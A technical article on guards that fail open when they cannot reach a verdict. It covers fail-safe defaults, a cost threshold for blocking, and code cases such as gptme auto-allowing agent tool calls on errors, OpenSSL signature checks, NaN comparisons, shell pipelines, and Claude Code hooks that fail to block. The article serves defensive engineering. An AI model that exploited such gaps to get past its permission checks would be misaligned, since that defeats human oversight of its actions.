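# Fail-open guard conditions in safety checks written by AI agents

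## What a guard does when it cannot reach a verdict

A *guard* is code whose result decides whether an action may proceed, such as a login check or a script that must pass before a company releases new software. A working guard returns a *verdict*, either permit or block. But a guard can crash, a service it depends on can go down, or a result can come back in a form the program cannot use. The guard *fails open* if the surrounding code then lets the action proceed, and *fails closed* if the code stops it. The choice between the two is an old topic in computer security, and it now also concerns code that AI agents write. An *agent* is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools to read, write and run code.

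Take a program that deletes customer records. Before each deletion it calls a policy service, a separate program that holds the rules about who may do what:

```python
def may_delete(user, record):
    reply = policy_service.check(user, "delete", record, timeout=2)
    return reply["decision"] == "permit"
```

If the service replies "permit" within two seconds, the function returns True and the deletion goes ahead. If it replies "block", the function returns False and the record stays. If the service is down, the call raises an *exception* after two seconds. An exception is a signal that interrupts the program and passes control to the code that handles that kind of error. The function then returns neither True nor False. This is a *missing verdict*, which occurs when a guard crashes, times out, does not run or returns something unusable.

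What happens to the record then depends on the code around the function. A programmer might write this:

```python
try:
    allowed = may_delete(user, record)
except Exception:
    allowed = False
```

This version fails closed, but it would fail open if the last word were True. Both versions use a *fallback value*, a default that stands in for a result the program could not obtain. Both also contain a *swallowed exception*, meaning that the code catches the error and discards it, so the rest of the program gets no indication that the policy service was down. Swallowing an exception is a different fault from failing open, since the version above does it and still protects the record. But if the user was entitled to delete the record, the result is a *false block*, the refusal of a legitimate action, with no trace of why.

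As long as the policy service is up, the two versions behave identically. A *functional test*, which checks that software does what someone asked for, would try one user who is allowed to delete the record and one who isn't, and both versions would pass. The difference shows up only under *fault injection*, deliberately breaking something a program depends on to see how the program responds.

A guard fails open when it reaches no verdict and the action goes ahead anyway, which is only one way a program can be insecure. A guard that finishes running and permits a harmful deletion has reached the wrong verdict, and a program with no permission check has no guard to fail. Both are serious faults, but counting them is little help in estimating how often guards fail open.

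A *self-written guard* is a guard whose code an agent wrote. Some self-written guards check the agent's own actions. For example, an agent cleaning up a database might write a script that confirms a backup exists before each deletion. Others are part of the software the agent is building, as `may_delete` would be in a shop's web application, and keep running after the agent has finished. A permission prompt that human engineers built into the agent's tools is not a self-written guard.

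### Fail-safe defaults

The usual source for the idea that guards should fail closed is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It sets out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of these, "fail-safe defaults", is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". A system should deny access by default and list the conditions that grant it, rather than allow access by default and list the exceptions. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the principle to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier.

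Their first reason was that designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some of the objects that need protecting, and it is safer if those objects are inaccessible. The second was that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. So even if programmers made both kinds of mistake equally often, one would expect mistakes that let people in to accumulate in running software, because nothing prompts anyone to fix them.

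The last line of `may_delete` follows the principle by testing whether the decision equals "permit", so an unexpected reply such as "error" leads to a refusal. If it tested whether the decision differs from "block", the same reply would allow the deletion.

The 1975 wording covers cases that nobody specified and mistakes in design or coding. It does not strictly cover a correctly written policy service that times out, but security practice has extended the principle to that case. In Cornucopia, a card game for finding threats in a software design, the guidance on one card reads: "Error handling logic associated with security controls should deny access by default." The same card also has a warning against relying on some other service to handle the error, as `may_delete` does if nobody wraps it in a `try` block.

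Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles served best as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one needs careful review to make sure that someone has accounted for any resulting trouble or that it does not matter.

### How security catalogues classify the fault

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws, lists "Failing Open" as an alternate term for *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely". The entry describes a product that encounters an error and, by design, falls back to a state less secure than others available to it, such as using the weakest encryption algorithm or the most permissive access rules.

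MITRE's definition is broader than a guard failing open, because it includes a program that drops to a weak cipher, which has not necessarily let a forbidden action through. It is also narrower, because it covers only what the design requires, whereas a guard can fail open because a programmer decided it should or never thought about the error. Yet MITRE notes that most publicly reported cases came from implementation errors, and that design flaws of this kind rarely become public because they are hard to fix.

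That remark about reporting dates from January 2008, when there were few public examples. By the end of August 2026, GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 129 records under the entry. This count is a poor measure of how common the fault is, because it includes at least one duplicate and presumably leaves out many cases filed under other entries. MITRE advises people who classify vulnerabilities to look for a more specific entry before using this one.

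The records do show that software built around agents can fail open. The duplicate concerned OpenClaw, an open-source agent program whose handlers for the chat service Mattermost could "fall open" when a message lacked its channel type. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125256 Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open') in OpenClaw* (2026) gives a low risk rating to another OpenClaw flaw, which let a user install an untrusted plugin although its security scan had failed. Both cases illustrate the pattern of letting an action go ahead when a check fails or lacks information it needs, but they are evidence about self-written guards only if an agent wrote the code.

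OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, gave the subject more prominence in the 2025 edition of its list, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks*. The new tenth category, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", groups 24 CWE entries, and its description mentions failing open alongside improper error handling and logical errors.

OWASP's new category is good evidence that security practitioners take mishandled errors seriously, but it gives no rate for fail-open guards. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists the category's 24 members, including CWE-636. Some of the others are closely related, such as detecting an error and then taking no action, or leaving a return value unchecked. Others have little to do with guards, such as dividing by zero, showing sensitive information in an error message, or lacking a custom error page. OWASP counts an application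 if testers found at least one instance of a weakness in it, so an application could enter the figures for this category because of a careless error page alone.

### When failing open is right

Failing closed sometimes does more harm than the guard could prevent. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that the 1975 principle rests on an unstated assumption that people use a computer system in order to use information. Under that assumption, denial is safe because if the system refuses Alice another file, she still has everything she had before she asked. But software now also controls physical things, and there a refusal can leave a person unable to stop something that is going wrong.

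One of Massacci's examples is a heating system in the Finnish town of Lappeenranta. An attacker flooded its internet connection with traffic, so the heating controllers could not reach their remote server. They rebooted to try again and got stuck in a loop that shut the heating down. After a freezing week, the remedy was to disconnect the system by hand and reconnect it behind a firewall. This was not a case of failing closed, since no guard refused access, but Massacci uses it to ask what would have happened if the controllers had also rejected manual access until they could reach the server. A rule meant to keep strangers away would then have locked out the people standing next to the heaters.

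Massacci's other main example is the March 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX, in which the pilots tried to override software that was pushing the nose down because of faulty sensor readings. This example fits the argument less well because the software did reach a verdict, though a wrong one based on bad data. The crash does support the wider claim that denying control to a human is not automatically safe.

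There is also a security argument for failing open, and it comes from the same 1975 paper. Saltzer and Schroeder counted it as a violation when an intruder prevents legitimate users from reaching their information. If a guard fails closed, anyone who can break the guard can do this. An attacker who cannot get into a hospital's records might settle for crashing the permission service, which would lock the doctors out.

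Physical security has long handled this by setting a different default for each direction of travel. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which lets people out in an emergency but does not let outsiders in. Software standards have been less helpful. Massacci points to a US Department of Homeland Security catalogue of security measures for industrial control systems, which requires an organisation to select an appropriate failure mode, open or closed, but does not explain how.

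Keeping an essential service alive is a good reason to fail open. MITRE gives a weaker reason as typical, which is that designers want a product to "fail functional" (keep working after an error) to hold down administration and support costs. Both reasons depend on comparing the harm of a false block with the harm of letting something bad through, and simple arithmetic shows how large the difference has to be to justify failing open.

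### A threshold for blocking

Suppose a guard has just broken and an action is waiting. Let *b* be the chance that the action is harmful, given that the guard broke. Let *L* be the loss from allowing a harmful action, and *C* the loss from blocking a legitimate one. For simplicity, assume that blocking a harmful action or allowing a legitimate one causes no loss.

If the program lets the action proceed, the expected loss is *bL*. If the program blocks it, the action was legitimate with probability 1 − *b*, so the expected cost is (1 − *b*)*C*. Blocking is cheaper when

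*bL* > (1 − *b*)*C*.

Collecting the terms in *b* gives *b*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, and so the rule is to block when

*b* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a false block costs $50 in staff time and annoyance, and a harmful deletion costs $10,000, the guard should block when the probability of harm exceeds 50 / 10,050, or about 0.5%. It should therefore block even if 99 out of 100 of the actions it cannot reach a verdict on are legitimate. If mistakenly stopping an essential service costs $100,000 and the loss from a harmful action is still $10,000, the threshold rises to about 91%, and the guard should nearly always fail open.

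The hardest quantity to estimate is *b*. The base rate, which is the share of harmful requests among all requests, is too low an estimate when harmful requests break the guard more often than benign ones do. Suppose the base rate is 0.1%. A programmer who uses it for *b* will conclude that the guard should fail open, because 0.1% is well under 0.5%, but the true value of *b* may be above 0.5%.

There are ordinary reasons to expect that they will. Hostile input is often malformed or enormous, which is just the sort of input that crashes a parser or runs past a time limit. Some attackers break the guard on purpose. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the guard breaks on 20% of harmful requests and 1% of benign ones. Out of 100,000 requests:

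| | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Guard breaks | 20 | 999 |
| Loss if the guard fails open | $200,000 | $0 |
| Loss if the guard fails closed | $0 | $49,950 |

The guard breaks on 1,019 requests, 20 of which are harmful. So *b* is 20 / 1,019, or about 2%, which is twenty times the base rate and four times the threshold. Failing closed does about a quarter as much damage as failing open.

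With these costs and this base rate, blocking becomes the better choice once the guard breaks about five times as often on harmful requests as on benign ones. That condition is easy to meet for a guard that parses input from strangers.

In one common situation, though, the policy service goes down entirely and the guard breaks on every request, so a missing verdict carries no information about the request. Then *b* is the base rate, 0.1%. At these prices, failing open on 100,000 requests during the outage would cost $1 million, while blocking them all would cost almost $5 million. So the same guard might reasonably fail closed when a particular request crashes it and fail open when the whole service is down. The `try` block shown earlier cannot distinguish these cases because it treats every exception the same way.

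Even in an outage, the base rate is safe to use only if it stays constant. Here, blocking becomes the better choice again if the share of harmful requests rises fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, and an attacker who learns that the guard is open has good reason to send more of them. An attacker may also have caused the outage. MITRE gives an example from network hardware. A switch normally uses a table of addresses to send traffic only to the intended machine. An attacker who floods the switch with forged addresses can overflow the table, and some switches then fall back to broadcasting everything, including to the attacker. This keeps the network running, but an attack is one of the likelier explanations for the overflow, so the historical share of hostile traffic is almost useless for estimating *b*.

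The threshold also depends on how much damage the action could do. If a request could do at most $200 of damage and *C* is still $50, the threshold is 20%, so a *b* of 2% is too low to justify blocking. If the request could erase a database worth $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.005%, and even the base rate of 0.1% is twenty times that, which is enough to justify blocking. Using the same fallback value for both requests will therefore give the wrong result for one of them.

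## How validation and permission checks turn an error into a pass

One visible word determined whether the `try` block around `may_delete` failed open or closed. In other code, a fail-open check is harder to spot because the error becomes an ordinary value, such as an empty list or −1, well before the line that lets the action proceed.

### An exception followed by "allow"

Until March 2026 the plainest form of the fault was present in gptme, an open-source agent. A code editor can connect to gptme and control which tools the agent may use. Before gptme runs a shell command or writes a file, it asks the editor for permission. In simplified form, the code was:

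```python
try:
    response = await client.request_permission(tool_call)
    return response.allowed
except Exception:
    return True
```

If the connection dropped while gptme was waiting for the editor to approve a tool call, `request_permission` raised an exception and the `except` branch returned True, so the tool ran as if the editor had approved it. A timeout or a malformed response had the same effect. *Fail-Closed* (Bob, 2026), a blog post about the bug, reports that three separate code paths had this pattern. The fix was to return False instead.

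Someone had chosen this behaviour, because the code logged a warning that it was "auto-allowing" the call, and the project had a test named `test_permission_request_exception_auto_allows`. The fix renamed the test to end in `denies`. Bob guesses that the reasoning was that users want the agent to keep running and are watching it anyway. That is hard to defend by the threshold in the previous section, because the action awaiting permission might be a shell command that deletes files, while after a false block the user usually just has to retry. Bob does not say whether a person or an agent wrote the handlers.

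After the fix, gptme still allows every tool call if nobody has configured a permission system. So it has to distinguish having no permission system from having one that isn't responding. If a bug made gptme lose the setting, it would presumably treat an unresponsive permission system as a missing one and allow every tool call again.

### A fallback value that looks like success

*AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, includes a short listing of a function that saves data and returns "ok" whether or not the save worked. Put in front of a deletion, such a function would look like this:

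```python
def back_up(record):
    try:
        storage.save(record)
        return {"status": "ok"}
    except Exception:
        log.warning("backup failed")
        return {"status": "ok"}

if back_up(record)["status"] == "ok":
    delete(record)
```

If the storage is full, `save` raises an exception, the `except` branch logs a warning and returns "ok", and the program deletes a record that has no backup. The final test doesn't prevent this, even though it accepts only the exact word "ok", because success and failure produce the same value. The smallest fix is to return "failed" from the `except` branch.

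*AIRA* labels its listing "AI-typical" and sets it beside a "human-typical" version that raises an exception. Both listings were written to illustrate a point, so they aren't evidence of how often people or models write either version.

A fallback value can also do this with no exception at all:

```python
if policy.get("needs_approval", False):
    ask_for_approval()
```

The second argument is the value Python returns if the setting is absent. If someone misspells the setting's name in the policy file, the lookup returns False and the action goes ahead without approval. Changing False to True makes the program require approval in that case.

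### A result with two meanings

```python
def find_secrets(path):
    try:
        return scanner.run(path)
    except ScannerError:
        return []

if find_secrets(path) == []:
    publish(path)
```

An empty list should mean that the scanner read the file and found nothing. Here it can also mean that the scanner could not open the file, and the program publishes the file in both cases. The smallest fix is to delete the `try` and `except` lines, so that the exception stops the program before it reaches `publish`.

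*Swallowed Exceptions*, an entry in an online taxonomy of faults in AI-written code, gives a similar example from outside security. A function sets up an agent's long-term memory and returns None, Python's value for "nothing", if anything goes wrong. Returning None is correct if the user never configured a memory, but misleading if the configuration file is corrupt.

The entry's corrected version first checks whether the file exists, and logs a warning if loading then fails in one of a few expected ways. But it still returns None after those failures. This is acceptable when loading an agent's memory, where the worst result is that the agent forgets. If a function that loads a list of forbidden commands did the same, and its caller took None to mean that nothing is forbidden, the guard would still fail open despite logging a warning.

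Some functions of this kind are harmless. The same entry accepts one that tests whether text is a whole number by trying to convert it and returning False on a `ValueError`. The handler catches only the error that a failed conversion raises, so False always means the text is not a whole number.

An ambiguous result can also err towards refusal. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, had a language model review five files from open-source agent programs. In the file from Goose, the model flagged a function called `detect_read_only_tools`, which returns a plain list and can't report an error. An empty list could mean that no tool is read-only or that the detection failed. If Goose skips approval only for tools on the list, as the function's name suggests, an empty list caused by a failure would lead to a few unnecessary approval prompts but wouldn't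 let any tool skip approval.

The model also flagged code in Hermes, another agent, that swallows every exception. Kwon illustrates this type of fault with a handler that returns "deny". This fails closed, but the caller cannot tell a refusal from an error. A human tester who read the files independently also noticed the Hermes problem but did not list the one in Goose.

### An error code that counts as true

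Many older libraries report errors through numbers instead of exceptions. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, has a function called `EVP_VerifyFinal` that checks a digital signature. It returns 1 if the signature is valid, 0 if it is invalid and −1 if an error prevented the check. When a program connects to a secure website, a signature check of this kind helps to confirm that the site is not an impostor. OpenSSL's own code for that step had this shape:

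```c
if (!EVP_VerifyFinal(...)) {
    /* reject the connection */
}
```

In the C language, 0 counts as false and every other number counts as true. The exclamation mark means "not". An invalid signature gives 0, "not false" is true, and the program rejects the connection. A malformed signature gives −1, which counts as true, so "not true" is false. The program skips the rejection and carries on as if the signature were valid. The correction is to reject whenever the result is less than or equal to zero:

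```c
if (EVP_VerifyFinal(...) <= 0) {
```

OpenSSL's advisory *Incorrect checks for malformed signatures* (2009) describes this flaw, CVE-2008-5077. An attacker who ran a malicious server or could intercept a connection could get past the check by sending a malformed signature. The flaw affected programs that used any OpenSSL release before 0.9.8j to connect to servers with DSA or ECDSA signing keys. Connections to servers with RSA keys were not affected.

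The operators of those servers could not fix the fault themselves, because it was in the client software. OpenSSL advised them to ensure that all their clients upgraded, or to stop using DSA and ECDSA certificates. Even after a site replaced its certificate, an attacker could keep impersonating it until the old one expired, unless the owner revoked that certificate and clients checked for revocations.

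An honest server is unlikely to send a malformed signature, so a −1 result was good evidence of an attack, but the code treated it as a pass.

OpenSSL's own programmers misread the three return values even though all three were documented. The patch tightens about a dozen tests of this kind across the library. A few of the changes had no security implication, according to a draft advisory reproduced in *CVE-2008-5077 OpenSSL Incorrect checks for malformed signatures* (Cox, 2008).

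Another encryption library, GnuTLS, had a flaw with the same result five years later. Hoger (2014) reports in *CVE-2014-0092 gnutls* that certain errors during certificate verification made the library return success. A specially made certificate could therefore pass even though no trusted authority had issued it.

Languages that convert values automatically offer another route to the same mistake. InvoicePlane, an invoicing program, compared a user's role with the required role using PHP's loose operator `!=`, as GCVE records in an entry from September 2026. In outline:

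```php
if ($user_type != $required_role) { deny(); }
```

PHP's loose comparison treats `true` as equal to every nonzero number. If the session store returned `true` where the program expected a role number, the two would count as equal and the program would not deny access. The strict operator `!==` compares without converting types, so it would deny access in this case, but it also refuses a legitimate user whose role arrives as the text "1" instead of the number 1. The flaw needs an unusual session store, so few installations were probably at risk.

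### A rule that holds for an empty list

```python
if all(result.passed for result in test_results):
    release()
```

Python's `all` returns True for an empty list, because no member of the list breaks the rule. If the test program crashes before it produces any results, and the calling code ends up with an empty list, the release goes ahead with no tests passed. The smallest correction is to require at least one result:

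```python
if test_results and all(result.passed for result in test_results):
```

This version still releases the software if the test program crashes after running three of forty tests and all three pass. To catch that, the code has to compare the number of results with the number of tests it expected.

When reviews fail to load and leave an empty list, the wording of the rule determines whether the release goes ahead. `any` returns False for an empty list, so "release if any reviewer approved" blocks the release, while "release unless any reviewer objected" allows it.

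### Comparisons with NaN and NULL

NaN, short for "not a number", is a special value that stands for a numerical result that does not exist, such as infinity minus infinity. Asking whether NaN is greater or less than some number always gives the answer false. That matters in code like this:

```python
if risk_score > 0.8:
    block()
```

If the calculation of the score goes wrong and leaves NaN, the condition is false and the action proceeds. One small correction is to turn the test around:

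```python
if not risk_score <= 0.8:
    block()
```

The code now defines what it permits and blocks everything else, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to a single line. Python's `math.isfinite` makes the intention clearer and also catches infinite values.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3405* (2026), a record in a public vulnerability database, describes this fault in vLLM, a program for running language models. Users can set a "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, and vLLM rejected values below zero. NaN is not below zero, so it passed this check and reached the graphics processors, where it could crash the process and degrade the service for everyone using it. Positive infinity also passed, because it is greater than zero. The fix was a check with `math.isfinite`.

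OSV's *CVE-2026-82734* (2026) describes a similar gap in Ash, a framework for building applications. NaN passed both the minimum and maximum checks a programmer had set, so Ash stored it, and later requests that used it in calculations failed.

Both cases show that range checks let NaN through, but the NaN could come straight from a user's request, so neither is an example of an internal error opening a permission check. Kwon's reviewing model found a case slightly closer to an internal error. In the agent program OpenHuman, a stored memory with NaN as its date would get the highest possible freshness score. But that file ranks memories and does not permit or block anything.

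Databases have a related value, NULL, which marks missing or unknown data. Suppose a shop limits its refunds like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE refunds (
    amount numeric,
    approved_limit numeric,
    CHECK (amount <= approved_limit)
);
```

If the shop's program cannot look up the limit and stores NULL instead, the comparison also gives NULL, because the amount can't be compared with an unknown limit. According to its documentation, PostgreSQL, a widely used database, accepts a row if the check is true or NULL, so it accepts a refund of any size. Adding `NOT NULL` after `approved_limit numeric` makes the database reject the row.

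People are surprised that check constraints can accept NULL. In *Check constraints do not seem to be working!!!*, Samokhvalov (2020) answered a user whose table had accepted rows containing NULL despite two constraints.

SQL treats the same condition differently in a query and in a constraint. A query that selects refunds `WHERE amount <= approved_limit` returns only the rows for which the condition is true, and leaves out those where it is NULL, but a constraint with the same condition accepts them. So a programmer who moves a rule from a query into a constraint can change it from failing closed to failing open without changing the condition.

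### An exit status lost in the shell

Programs that run from a command line report their outcome with a number called an exit status. Zero means success and anything else normally means failure. Shell scripts, which chain such programs together, can easily lose this number:

```bash
scan_for_secrets changes.txt | tee scan.log
./release.sh
```

The vertical bar creates a pipeline that passes the scanner's output to `tee`, which saves a copy in a file. *Pipelines*, in GNU's Bash manual, explains that a pipeline's exit status is normally that of its last command. If the scanner crashes, `tee` still saves an empty log successfully, so the pipeline counts as a success and the release runs.

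The same line would also hide secrets that the scanner finds, if the scanner reports them through its exit status. Unlike most of the forms described so far, this fault would therefore show up in a test with one planted secret.

The correction is a line at the top of the script:

```bash
set -eo pipefail
```

The `pipefail` option makes the pipeline fail if any command in it fails, and `-e` ends the script at that point.

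Whether a script has this protection can depend on a setting outside the script. CloudBees makes software that builds and releases code automatically. According to its documentation, a script on Linux runs in Bash with `-e` alone by default, and with `pipefail` too if the user specifies `bash` as the shell. Without the `set` line, the two-line script above would release the code after a crashed scan under the default setting, but would stop if the user had specified `bash`.

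### A commit scanner that lost its rules

*When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* (Pant, 2026) describes a guard that had two faults of this kind, one after the other. Git, which most developers use to record changes to source code, can run a script called a pre-commit hook before it saves a commit (a set of changes). If the hook exits with a nonzero status, Git abandons the commit. Pant's hook scanned each commit for passwords and other confidential text.

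The hook was a shell script that got its search patterns from a helper program written in Python:

```bash
eval "$(python3 helper.py)"
```

The shell runs the helper, collects whatever it prints, and passes that text to `eval`, which executes it as shell commands. The helper needed PyYAML, an add-on package for Python. Pant's computer had three copies of Python. The everyday one had the package, so the hook normally worked, but some sessions could pick a copy without it. The error then travelled like this:

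1. Python failed to load PyYAML. The helper printed an error message and no patterns, and exited with a failure status.
2. `eval` received an empty string. Bash treats executing an empty string as a success, so the failure status disappeared.
3. The hook now had an empty list of patterns, and no commit can match a pattern on an empty list.
4. The hook exited with zero, and Git saved the commit.

The error message appeared in the commit output, but nobody noticed it. Pant learned how long the hook had been weakened only from a later audit.

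Adding `set -e` to this script would not have helped, because `eval` had already replaced the failure with a success. The smallest correction is to store the helper's output first and stop if the helper failed:

```bash
policy="$(python3 helper.py)" || exit 1
eval "$policy"
```

Pant's repair did this and also refused an empty set of patterns, but the version of the hook in use on July 29 still had another hole. After the scan, the hook removed any matches that an allowlist permitted. It used `grep`, a search program, with an option that keeps only the lines that do *not* match a pattern. With simpler names, the line was:

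```bash
matches=$(echo "$matches" | grep -ivE "$allowlist" || true)
```

The last part, `|| true`, means "if that fails, run `true` instead", and `true` is a command that always succeeds. Pant later ran four versions of the filter on a harmless test match to see what came out:

| Allowlist pattern | Exit status | What remains of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, does not permit the match | 0 | The match |
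| Valid, permits the match | 1 | Nothing |
| Invalid | 2 | Nothing |
| Invalid, followed by `\|\| true` | 0 | Nothing |

If a typing error made the allowlist invalid, `grep` failed, `|| true` hid the failure, and an empty string replaced the list of suspicious text. The hook then had nothing to block, so a single bad pattern in the allowlist could let through every match that reached the filter.

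There is a sensible reason to write `|| true` here. `grep` returns 1 when the allowlist permits every match, which is a good outcome, and a script running with `-e` would stop there and cause a false block. The trouble is that `|| true` covers status 2 as well. A narrower version accepts 1 and stops on anything higher:

```bash
matches=$(echo "$matches" | grep -ivE "$allowlist") || [ $? -eq 1 ] || exit 1
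```

Nearly every hand-made wrapper script that Pant inspected had some version of the `eval` problem, including snippets people had copied between projects. This is one person's experience with an unknown number of scripts. Pant also doesn't say who wrote the faulty hook, so the case isn't evidence that agents write such guards more often than people do.

Much shorter scripts can lose an error in the same way. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, has a sample script that stops the agent from running `rm`, the command that deletes files. Users can register such a script as a hook, which Claude Code runs before each shell command. Reduced to its logic, the sample is:

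```bash
command=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command')
if [[ "$command" == rm* ]]; then
    exit 2
fi
exit 0
```

Claude Code describes the proposed command in structured text, and a separate program, `jq`, extracts the command from it. If `jq` is not installed, `command` is an empty string. An empty string does not begin with "rm", so the script exits with zero and does not block the command. Claude Code's ordinary permission rules still apply, but this guard has failed open. The shell's error message about the missing program goes only to a debugging log. Adding `|| exit 2` to the end of the first line fixes the guard.

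### A check that never runs

A guard can also be correct in every line and have no effect because nothing runs it. In Python, one missing word is enough:

```python
async def may_delete(user, record):
    reply = await policy_service.check(user, "delete", record)
    return reply["decision"] == "permit"

if may_delete(user, record):
    delete(record)
```

This version of `may_delete` is asynchronous, so the program can do other work while it waits for the reply. In Python, calling an asynchronous function only returns an object that represents the work to be done, and `await` starts that work. The `if` line has no `await`, so it tests the object itself, which Python counts as true. The program therefore deletes the record for any user, without contacting the policy service. Python may print a warning, but the program continues. The correction is `if await may_delete(user, record):`.

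Configuration mistakes can also keep a guard from running. Git ignores a hook if its file isn't marked as executable. In Claude Code, if the path to a hook is mistyped, the hook never starts, and by default the action still goes ahead, with an error notice that the user may not read.

Claude Code lets an action proceed after most hook failures. According to Anthropic's documentation, an exit status of 2 blocks the action, but any other nonzero status normally does not. That includes 1, the conventional status for failure and the one Python returns when a script crashes. A hook that times out does not block the action either. So a developer who adapts a Git hook for Claude Code and keeps its `exit 1` lines will usually have a guard that detects and reports forbidden commands but does not block them.

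Since version 2.1.295, users can change this default by adding one setting to the hook:

```json
"onFailure": "block"
```

Claude Code then blocks the action if the hook crashes, times out or cannot start. The setting makes no difference to the `rm` script above when `jq` is missing, because the script exits with zero, which Claude Code treats as success.

It also can't help if Claude Code never tries to start the hook. Each hook has a "matcher", a pattern that determines which tools trigger it. Someone who wants to check every tool from a server called `memory` might write `mcp__memory`. Claude Code compares that text with the full name of each tool, such as `mcp__memory__create_entities`, and finds no match, so the hook never runs. No error notice appears because nothing has failed. The pattern that works is `mcp__memory__.*`.

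## How retries, health checks and monitors report success wrongly

Some guards run repeatedly, and others run once and return a result that the program uses later. Either kind can wrongly let an action through, even when every check is correct, if the surrounding code miscounts attempts or mishandles old results.

### A retry loop that runs out of attempts

Many errors are temporary, so programs often repeat a failed operation. This code tries up to three times to scan a release for secrets before publishing it:

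```python
for attempt in range(3):
    try:
        scan(release)
        break
    except ScannerError:
        time.sleep(10)

publish(release)
```

Suppose `scan` raises `SecretFound` if it finds a secret and `ScannerError` if it can't finish. Nothing catches `SecretFound`, so finding a secret stops the program. A clean scan reaches `break`, which leaves the loop, and the release goes out. If the scanner is down, each attempt raises `ScannerError` and the program waits ten seconds. After the third wait, the loop ends normally and the program runs `publish`, just as it would after a clean scan.

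Python has a small correction for this. A loop can have an `else` branch, which runs only if the loop ended without reaching `break`:

```python
else:
    raise RuntimeError("the scan never finished")
```

Another correct approach is to re-raise the last error. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a paper on auditing agents for the damage they do, describes test software that calls a model up to three times. If all three calls fail, the software raises the error and records the run as errored.

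*If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?* (Stoica, Sethi and colleagues, 2024) includes a simplified version of a retry loop from Hadoop, a system for storing and processing data on many machines. The loop ends early if the server refuses access and ends normally if the attempts run out, but the code returns `null` in both cases. Whether anything fails open then depends on how the caller interprets `null`.

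Retrying also depends on the software detecting a failure. In *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks*, Klymenko (2026) tested Spring AI and LangChain4j, two frameworks that connect applications to language models, against a fake model provider with fifteen scripted failures. In one script, the provider closed the connection after sending three of an answer's eight pieces. Both frameworks returned the partial answer as complete and recorded a success, so nothing triggered a retry. If a guard asked a model to list its objections to a code change and the answer was cut off this way, the guard would miss any objection in the last five pieces.

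### Errors that never clear

Some errors recur no matter how many times a program retries. An overloaded server may recover in a few seconds, but one that rejects a password will reject the same password again.

Hadoop's programmers intended their retry loop to stop on an `AccessControlException`, which signals a refused permission. But other parts of Hadoop could wrap that exception in a more general `HadoopException`, which the loop always retried. The fix was to check the exception inside the wrapper.

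In one experiment in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents permanently lost their working environment late in a task, and the software running them retried automatically. No later operation in the environment succeeded in any of the 101 runs with these retries.

A pointless retry does not open a guard by itself, because the action is still waiting. It becomes dangerous if the wait outlasts a time limit somewhere else. In Klymenko's tests, a provider that never answered held up a call for 243 seconds under Spring AI's default settings and 181 seconds under LangChain4j's. If several layers of a program each retry on their own, the retry counts multiply and the total wait can reach tens of minutes, according to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a paper on the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools.

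Suppose a Claude Code hook keeps retrying a policy service with an expired password until the hook times out. Under Claude Code's default setting, the guard would fail open on every action until someone renewed the password, and the most obvious symptom would be a slower agent.

### Two studies of retry code

Stoica and colleagues looked for retry bugs in the issue trackers of eight popular Java systems. They kept reports from April 2018 to November 2023 that developers had accepted as bugs and had fixed or written a patch for, which left 70:

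| What went wrong | Bugs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to retry | 25 (36%) | Nine retried an error that could not clear, and eight did not retry one that could |
| When to retry, and how often | 23 (33%) | Ten did not pause between attempts, and 13 had a faulty limit on attempts |
| How to retry | 22 (31%) | Some left behind half-finished work from the first attempt |

One of the faulty limits was in HDFS, Hadoop's file system, which stopped retrying only when the number of attempts equalled a configured maximum. A negative maximum therefore made it retry forever. A guard that retries forever in effect blocks the action it checks until an outside time limit ends the wait.

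Stoica and colleagues then built a tool, Wasabi, to find more bugs of this kind. It used GPT-4 and a conventional code analyser to locate retry code, then injected errors to make that code run during the systems' existing tests. It injected an error once to see whether the program recovered, and up to 100 times in a row to see whether it ever stopped retrying. GPT-4 and the analyser also looked for bugs directly in the source code. Wasabi reported 191 problems, and the researchers judged 109 of them to be real. Without Wasabi, the existing tests had not exercised any of the faulty retry logic.

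Wasabi's tests checked for loops without a limit or a pause, and for injected errors that caused a different error, so the 109 bugs are not a count of guards that fail open. The scanning loop above has both a limit and a pause, and it swallows the error. Wasabi would probably miss it unless one of the program's own tests failed because no scan had taken place.

In *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, Mehan and Saluja (2026) used text patterns to search 200 popular open-source Python projects for retry code. The projects were microservice applications, which are split into small services that call one another. They found retry code in 23 projects, or 11.5%. To see how much the patterns had missed, they searched 30 of the other 177 projects in full and found retry code in ten. If a third of all 177 contain it, the true share is about 41%, with a plausible range of 28.5% to 56.8%. Most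 of the missed code was in hand-written loops, where programmers are most likely to forget what happens after the last attempt.

Mehan and Saluja found 113 retry configurations in 23 Python projects. Of these, 35 retried with no delay, and only one randomised its delay, which keeps many clients from retrying at the same instant. Of the 73 that set a limit, 32 allowed more than five retries. One project supplied 23 of the configurations, so these counts reflect a few projects more than Python code in general. They did not record what the code did once the retries ran out, so their study does not show how often the code continued as if the operation had succeeded.

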